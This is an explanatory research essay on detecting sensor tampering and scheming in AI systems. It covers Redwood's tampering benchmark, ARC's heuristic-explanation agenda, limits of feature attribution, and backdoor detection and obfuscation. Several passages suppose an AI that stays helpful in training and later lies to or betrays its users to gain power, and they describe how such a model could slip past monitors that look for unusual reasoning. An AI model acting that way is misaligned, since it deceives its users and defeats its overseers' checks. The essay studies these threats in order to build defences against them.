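The closest match to the vault is still *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, which researchers at Redwood Research published in 2023. Each input has several measurements, which can all be positive either because the desired outcome happened or because something tampered with them. The researchers score detectors only on inputs whose measurements are all positive, so detectors can't use the measurements to distinguish the two cases.

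The diamond programs are one of four datasets. The second contains stories in which an AI must reach a profit target and an auditor checks the bank's website, calls the bank and reviews the transaction records. In the third, the task is to decide whether a text meets a condition, given three signs that normally follow from that condition. In the fourth, it is to decide whether a computer program is correct, given the results of several test cases.

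For each dataset, the researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements. They had a trusted set, free of tampering, and a larger untrusted set that included unlabelled tampered examples. Some of the honest examples in the untrusted set involve unfamiliar actions, so a detector that flagged everything new would do badly. This makes the experiment a partial test of the problem of the clever defence.

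The most relevant technique uses examples in which tampering only partly succeeded. If one measurement is positive and another is negative, something has probably interfered. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish these inconsistent examples from trusted ones, then applied it to examples on which every measurement was positive. If failed and successful tampering look alike inside the network, the probe should detect both. The forum post *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* reports that the probe sometimes does detect successful tampering. The technique is a practical variant of the proposal to delete parts of a plan and see whether the sensors contradict each other.

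A second probe learned to distinguish trusted positive examples from untrusted ones, on the guess that tampered examples would look stranger than honest but unfamiliar ones. A third probe used the model's activations after information about whether all measurements were positive had been removed. The remaining technique retrained the whole model but left out some untrusted examples when training it to predict whether all measurements were positive.

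The results varied a great deal:

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy of measurement predictions (AUROC) | Detection of tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond programs | Codegen 350M | 0.97 | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Profit stories | Pythia 1.4B | 0.92 | The probe for inconsistent measurements did best |
| Text conditions | MPT 7B | 0.84 | The same probe beat the baselines but fell well short of the ceiling |
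| Program correctness | Codegen 2B | 0.77 | No technique beat the baselines |

(The ceiling is the performance of a probe that learns from the correct labels. The baselines fine-tune the model on the trusted set or use the measurement predictor as it is.)

The researchers say in one passage that none of the techniques comes close to the ceiling on the diamond programs, but their summary table shows four that do. They are similarly inconsistent about the profit stories, so it is hard to tell how close the techniques came to solving even the easier half of the benchmark. The failure on program correctness is clearer, but it could be due to the model's poor predictions of the measurements, the lack of strong traces of failed tampering in the data, or both.

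Little progress on the benchmark seems to have been published since then. A reader of the forum post released code and a measurement predictor for the diamond programs to help others replicate the work. Johnston and colleagues discuss the benchmark and use a similar trusted set, but their models give only one answer per question, so their setup lacks the benchmark's several agreeing measurements.

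The Redwood researchers took the idea of a cause of correlation from ARC and described their experiments as the first to try to use it. But their probe uses agreement between measurements only to sort the training examples, and it contains no explanation of why the measurements normally agree.

### Tests that nobody seems to have run

None of these studies tests an explanation of the covariance between outputs. That would mean deriving the covariance from the weights, applying the derivation to a new input and checking how much of the agreement it accounts for. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center proposed three small problems on which someone could try this:

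- A robot moves around a grid that contains walls, rocks of various colours and weights, and a diamond on a pressure plate in view of two cameras. After 200 timesteps a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the grid. A network predicts the colours that the cameras will see and the weight on the plate. The task is to tell a diamond that stayed in place from rocks of the right colour and weight that the robot has pushed into position.
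- Two sensors in a 100 × 100 Game of Life grid lie 50 cells apart on a diagonal, and an agent can insert gliders at the edge. In training, whenever the second sensor shows a live cell exactly 200 timesteps after the first, one glider has travelled between them. The task is to recognize when two separate gliders have produced the same readings.
- A network turns a string of 10,000 bits into an image, and a detector looks for a square near the center. The task is to tell a deliberately drawn square from four unrelated lines that happen to form one.

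ARC also suggested cases for ordinary language models. In one, a character gives consistent answers to a question that comes up twice in different words. The model may have recognized that the question was the same, or the answers may have matched by coincidence.

Nobody appears to have published results on the three small problems. ARC worked through a Game of Life example by hand, without a trained network. It expected that a classifier trained to tell the cases apart could solve the small problems. Solving them with mechanistic anomaly detection looked harder, but ARC thought such a solution would be fairly likely to extend to more difficult cases.

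The Game of Life problem would be especially good for comparing an explanation with a simple detector. If the training data also contain many gliders that hit only one sensor, then when a different glider hits each sensor, both gliders are ordinary and only their timing is a coincidence. A detector that measures how unusual the network's activity is may not flag this case, but the argument that one glider travelled from the first sensor to the second would clearly not apply.

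## Whether a joint explanation gives the reason for behaviour

Suppose someone derives the covariance of a network's camera and plate predictions from its weights, and the derivation still applies on a new input. Whether this explains why the network predicted two good readings depends on what kind of reason we want.

We might want to know which features of the input affected the outputs, such as the pixels that show a locked door. We might instead want to know what mechanism inside the network links the outputs, such as a quantity that tracks the diamond and is used in both predictions. Or we might want to know what the behaviour was for. An AI that recommends locking the vault may be protecting the diamond, or it may be keeping its owner's trust until it can take the diamond.

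A mechanistic explanation starts from the weights and inputs, while a teleological explanation starts from the training or a purpose. The same training can produce very different mechanisms. The Alignment Research Center compares two predictors. The simple one treats objects as basic things with stable properties, and the complex one simulates light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. Both predict that a diamond will still be there in the next frame. They have the same teleological explanation, so only a mechanistic explanation distinguishes them.

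Purpose can be part of a mechanism. If a network compares plans by how well they serve some goal, that comparison is a step in its calculation, so a full mechanistic explanation would include it.

### Whether attributions show what a model relies on

Attributions concern features, and even this kind of reason is harder to find than it seems. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness is another name for the efficiency axiom. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's credit depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both.

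They asked whether the credits show how the output would respond to a small change in a feature. For example, would a higher income improve an applicant's chance of a loan, or does a model respond to the watermark on an X-ray? They framed this as a choice between two candidate behaviours, such as rising and falling, and proved that any test using only the credits at one input satisfies

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

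Sensitivity is the probability of recognizing the behaviour in the least favourable model that has it, and specificity is the probability of ruling it out in the least favourable model that lacks it. In this worst-case sense, the credits are no better than a coin toss, for which the two probabilities add up to ½ + ½ = 1.

The proof relies on these methods comparing the input with reference inputs that may be far away. One can therefore build a model with any combination of local behaviour and credit by adjusting what the model does far from the input. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough for this, but linear models are not.

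Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst-case theorem might not matter much for networks trained in practice. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five containing tables of measurements and three containing images. For 20 inputs from each dataset, they varied one feature at a time and compared the results with the credits. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods, such as looking at the output's slope, did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on the images.

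I think attributions can still be useful despite this result. In the earlier tests with four images in a grid, the best pairwise methods assigned most of the credit for each word to the right image. But those tests measured how well a method finds which parts of the input matched, while Bilodeau and colleagues asked what would happen if a feature changed, so doing well on one task is little evidence about the other.

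### What carries over to a product

Applying SHAP directly to the product of deviations does not avoid the problem. Suppose two networks each have one input feature, x, which is −2 or 2 equally often in the reference data, and the new input has x = 1. In both networks, the plate output is b = x. In the first, the camera output is a = x. In the second, a also equals x at x = −2 and x = 2, but equals 4 − 3x near x = 1.

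In both networks, the outputs a and b average 0, have a covariance of 4, and both equal 1 on the new input. The SHAP credits are therefore the same: 1 for a, 1 for b, and −3 for their product. Yet raising x to 1.1 raises the product to 1.21 in the first network and lowers it to 0.77 in the second.

If the two lists of credits don't reveal how the outputs respond to a feature, a table made by multiplying them pair by pair doesn't either. But the theorem only covers credits at a single input. With one feature, the SHAP credits at every input would reveal the whole function up to a constant. So the theorem doesn't rule out learning something from an average of these tables over the training data, although it doesn't show that the average is reliable.

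*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) is more encouraging for joint attribution. It proves that credits for single features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and it gives a positive result for crediting whole groups. However, a group of correlated inputs is different from a pair of features that influence different outputs.

The alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues suggest is to run the model on many altered inputs. For one feature, they give a test that never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability

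1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Here n is the number of runs, δ is how far we alter the feature, ε is the smallest effect we want to detect, and L limits how steeply the output can change. If L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs are enough for a 92% chance of detection. For ten features at once, Bilodeau and colleagues put the number of runs needed at roughly 20,000.

We can use the same test on the product of two outputs, but the product can change more steeply than either output. If both outputs have L = 1 and neither deviation exceeds 2, the product's L can be as high as 4. With one feature, we then need 22 runs for a 90% chance of detection. Each run provides both outputs, so the method is practical for a few features, but we can't use it to learn how the network connects the outputs.

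### What a shared mechanism adds

Suppose one network calculates the diamond's state once and uses the result for both predictions, while another calculates it separately for each. The two networks have identical outputs and SHAP values on all the training data.

Suppose each calculation has an independent 1% chance of going wrong on an unfamiliar input. In the network with the shared calculation, both predictions go wrong on 1% of these inputs. In the network with separate calculations, both go wrong on only 0.01% of them, and when just one goes wrong, the predictions disagree. Agreement between the predictions is therefore good evidence that the calculations worked in the network with separate calculations, but no evidence of this in the network with the shared one. We need to know how the outputs are linked to judge how much evidence their agreement provides, and two separate attributions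 on the training data can't show this.

A mechanism also depends on conditions that may not hold in a new case. In one of the Alignment Research Center's examples, a robber swaps a diamond for a fake between two frames of video. Normally the diamond looks the same in both frames because light reflects off the same stable arrangement of atoms, but here the frames match because the robber copied the diamond's appearance.

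The usual explanation would fail even if the diamond were swapped for an atom-by-atom copy. The atoms in a diamond normally stay in place because small disturbances can't move them far, but the swap is a large disturbance that happens to end in the same arrangement. The note suggests that we could plausibly define an action as not stealing the diamond if it leaves the diamond on camera for the normal reason.

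### A concept that differs from ours

That example is about atoms in the world, whereas a mechanistic explanation is about quantities in the network. Ramana Kumar raised this problem in the comments on the Alignment Research Center's note. A network might use its own diamond-like concept, which matches "the diamond is safe" throughout training but not afterwards. The mechanistic explanation would then still apply on a new input where the diamond was gone. Vikrant Varma gave the example of an AI with an alien notion of when two objects are the same, which a robber could exploit.

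Paul Christiano, who wrote the note, replied that he was happy to assume that the network's concepts were as strange as possible. But he could not see how to complete the story by specifying what would happen to the diamond and what calculation would cover both that event and ordinary diamonds. He added that under the 1 − ε rule, only one of the permitted sub-explanations has to fail on the new input.

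In the example of the swap between frames, the network might represent "the same object" only as "an object that looks the same in the next frame". If so, it might predict the image after the swap by inferring that the robber is a skilled forger. The network doesn't use that step in ordinary scenes, so a sub-explanation can leave it out. Alternatively, the network might ignore the robber, and its prediction would be right only because the copy was good. It would then make the same prediction when the copy was bad, and people could train it on that mistake.

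This reply seems right for forgeries that sometimes fail, but it is less convincing for tampering that always works, because a network that ignores such tampering never makes a visible mistake.

Kumar also suggested that the approach was unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a network that "knows" the diamond is gone while the usual explanation still applies. But if "knowing" means that the usual explanation does not apply, no such network can exist. Christiano answered that we can look for cases where, by our intuitions, a network knows the difference but no heuristic argument captures it. We could also look for a training process that produces a coherent tampering plan that no heuristic argument distinguishes from honest behaviour. Those would be real tests, but nobody can settle them until "heuristic argument" is defined precisely.

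### Betrayal for the usual reason

The former ARC researcher who questioned the nanobot case also worries about a model's purpose. Suppose a model always does whatever will gain it power in the long run, which means being helpful during training but one day means betraying its users. He suggests that the model would betray them for its usual reason, so a monitor that looks for unusual reasons might not flag the betrayal.

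Christiano answered a similar objection from Varma by looking at a smaller step in the model's reasoning. Suppose this step computes whether to tell the truth, and its result is always "yes" in training. A sub-explanation that replaces the step with a constant "yes" still explains everything that varied in training. If the result is "no" on a new input and the model lies, this sub-explanation does not predict the lie.

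In the vault, let h be 1 when the model decides to be honest and 0 when it decides to lie, and let both outputs be

a = b = h × s + (1 − h) × 2

In training, h is always 1, so the covariance is Var(s) and we can explain it without h. On a new input where the robber takes the diamond, s = −2, but the model lies and both outputs are 2. With h fixed at 1, we wrongly estimate each output as −2.

The product of deviations would not reveal this lie, because −2 × −2 and 2 × 2 both equal 4, so a monitor must also compare each output with its own estimate.

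The former ARC researcher is still unsure whether anyone can draw the line in the right place. If we define the usual reason narrowly enough to exclude the lie, we may also flag an AI the first time it has a good reason to change a decision, such as refusing an order it has never had to refuse before. He also thinks that a scheming model may already have committed small acts of sabotage during training. Then h would vary during training, and we could not leave it out if its variation accounted for more than ε of the effect.

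Christiano's reply also doesn't establish why the model was honest during training. The model could have valued honesty or merely found it useful, and h would be 1 either way. The monitor can detect that the decision has changed without identifying the motive, and that may be enough to stop the betrayal.

### Carmichael numbers

These replies assume that the network's calculation contains a difference we can use. The Fermat test for primes shows how this assumption could fail, because every prime passes the test, but so do Carmichael numbers such as 561.

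Carmichael numbers are very rare, so a random number that passes the test is almost certainly prime. But if we use AI to search for a number that passes and also has some property that is rare among primes but common among other numbers, it may return a Carmichael number. ARC is concerned that an AI searching for plans with good predicted sensor readings could similarly return a plan that tampers with the sensors, particularly if tampering is easier than protecting the diamond.

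For primes, the Rabin–Miller test solves this problem. It uses the fact that when we divide by a prime, only 1 and −1 can have a square that leaves a remainder of 1. A standard way to calculate 2⁵⁶¹ is by repeated squaring, which produces 2¹⁴⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ along the way. Divided by 561, these leave remainders of 67 and 1. So the square of 67 leaves 1, although 67 is neither 1 nor −1, and 561 can't be prime. For the prime 563, the same procedure produces 2²⁸¹, which leaves 562. This is equivalent to −1, so the result is consistent with 563 being prime.

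The ordinary Fermat calculation therefore contains the numbers that distinguish 561 from a prime. But these numbers are no use to someone who doesn't know the fact about square roots. Similarly, a network's activations might contain information that distinguishes a safe diamond from tampering, even if we don't know what to look for.

ARC would like a method that automatically turns the Fermat test into a stronger test, for example by marking a few parts of the calculation and randomizing them. It does not have one, and notes that such a method would have to rediscover, without using any facts about numbers, something about primes that people did not know until the 1970s.

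In other cases, mechanisms are easier to tell apart. The comments on the 2022 note include an example about determinants. The determinant of a 2 × 2 table of numbers is the product of one diagonal minus the product of the other. If the rows are 1, 2 and 0, 0, the determinant is 0 because of where the zeros are. If the rows are 1, 2 and 2, 4, it is 0 because the two products, both 4, happen to cancel. We can distinguish the two cases by replacing every nonzero entry with a new random number. The first determinant will still be 0, but the second almost certainly won't be.

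The 20% estimate is Christiano's guess at the chance that the hopeful conjecture holds. It does not imply an 80% chance of trouble, because tampering might be detectable even if the general conjecture is false.

If no efficient method could recognize tampering, other approaches to AI safety would struggle too. Rewarding a network for honest answers, for example, can't teach it a distinction that no efficient calculation can make. One remaining hope is to make the sensors so hard to fool that only a deliberate plan would succeed. The part of the AI that proposes plans might then show signs of tampering, even if the part that predicts readings did not. Another hope is to make tampering harder than doing the job properly, but ARC is uneasy about relying on that with very capable systems.

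### When a hidden trigger is detectable

We know more about a simpler problem, which Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, set out as a game:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an ordinary function f, whose outputs are 0 or 1.
2. Chance selects a trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function that gives a different output from f on the trigger, but differs from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
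4. A defender receives either f and a random input or the altered function and the trigger, and has to tell which.

The attacker has to choose f before seeing the trigger. Otherwise, the attacker could choose an f that already treats the trigger specially and "alter" it by removing the special case, and the defender might have no way to tell which function was the original.

With unlimited computing time, a defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of 0s and 1s.

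The defender wins by predicting what the original function f would have output on the input in question. It runs the suspicious function on about 1/(5ε) random inputs, uses the results to make a prediction, and repeats this with new samples. Each sample has at least an 80% chance of containing no inputs whose outputs were altered. If most of the predictions disagree with the actual output, the defender rejects the input. But the general version of this method takes exponential time.

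A defender with limited computing time can still protect any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently. But for ordinary circuits of reasonable size, Christiano and colleagues proved under cryptographic assumptions that an attacker can scramble the altered circuit so thoroughly that no efficient detector does noticeably better than guessing.

Their most encouraging example for mechanistic explanation uses decision trees, which ask yes-or-no questions and give an answer at the end of each path. The defender counts the questions the tree asks about the input. Suppose the inputs are 50 random bits, each tree has at most 1,000 end points, and the attacker can change the output on at most one input in 2⁴⁰. A random input has at most about a 0.1% chance of needing 20 or more questions.

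If the trigger needed fewer than 20 questions in both trees, the two paths would check fewer than 40 bits. The trees would then disagree on every input that matched the trigger on those bits, which is more inputs than the attacker can change. So the trigger must need 20 or more questions in at least one tree. That is unlikely to be the original tree, because the attacker chose that tree before seeing the trigger. The defender can therefore run the tree once on an input and reject the input if the run takes 20 or more questions.

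This defence uses how the tree reached its answer and doesn't compare that answer with answers to other inputs. But a defence of this kind can easily examine the wrong part of a mechanism. The paper includes a logical formula, found by Thomas Read, that equals a simpler formula on every input except one. A natural defence, checking each step of the formula for an unusual combination of inputs, fails here because at every step each combination occurs on at least one in eight random inputs. The rare event appears only after we rewrite the formula and see that it treats a long run of 1s specially. This suggests that checking a neural network's neurons one at a time could miss an abnormal route that a better description of the whole calculation would reveal.

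Christiano and colleagues point out that scheming differs from their game in that nobody draws a trigger at random, and a defence based on learning may repeat the process that produced the scheming. But an AI's developers have its whole training history. In the scrambled circuit, a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily recognize the trigger. So an efficient way to tell the cases apart can exist even when the defender has no feasible way to find it.

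### Finding the explanation

ARC's plan is to define what counts as an explanation, find one, and check whether it applies to a new input. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC called finding an explanation the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk, because it had no simple reason to think this step was feasible.

If we had a formal definition of an explanation, a computcould check any proposed explanation against it, so we could search for one that meets the definition. If an explanation needs no more numbers than the network it explains, we might be able to find it while training the network. Each training step changes the network slightly, and a similarly small change to the explanation might keep it up to date. For GPT-3, a language model from 2020, the explanation could contain up to 175 billion numbers. Nobody could read it, but ARC's method only requires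 that a computer can use it.

An explanation can be larger than what it explains. The rules of the Game of Life take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but a correlation between two cells might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC answers that such a pattern can only produce a noticeable correlation if it appears fairly often when the model runs, so a search that uses as much computation as the model should find it too. This argument is reasonable for patterns that arise by chance on a simulated grid, but we would still need a way to recognize a pattern that a trained network represents in an unfamiliar way.

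*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a 2025 post by the former ARC researcher, adds that scheming poses a difficulty. The search has to find an explanation that covers scheming, which doesn't affect the model's measured performance, without wasting effort on everything else that doesn't affect it. A commenter who has since returned to ARC wrote under the post that ARC had much clearer answers to most of the post's questions in 2026, though they might not be more comforting.

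Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* estimates that only one to ten full-time researchers work on this large problem. In *returning to arc*, ARC's executive director says his main focus for the next six months will be finding these explanations and using them against misalignment. He expects ARC to grow rapidly.

Even if ARC reaches its current goal of matching sampling, an explanation could give an accurate prediction but be too coarse for the vault. An explanation that used one quantity for both "the diamond is safe" and "someone has fooled both sensors" could give exactly the right covariance and still apply to a tampered input.
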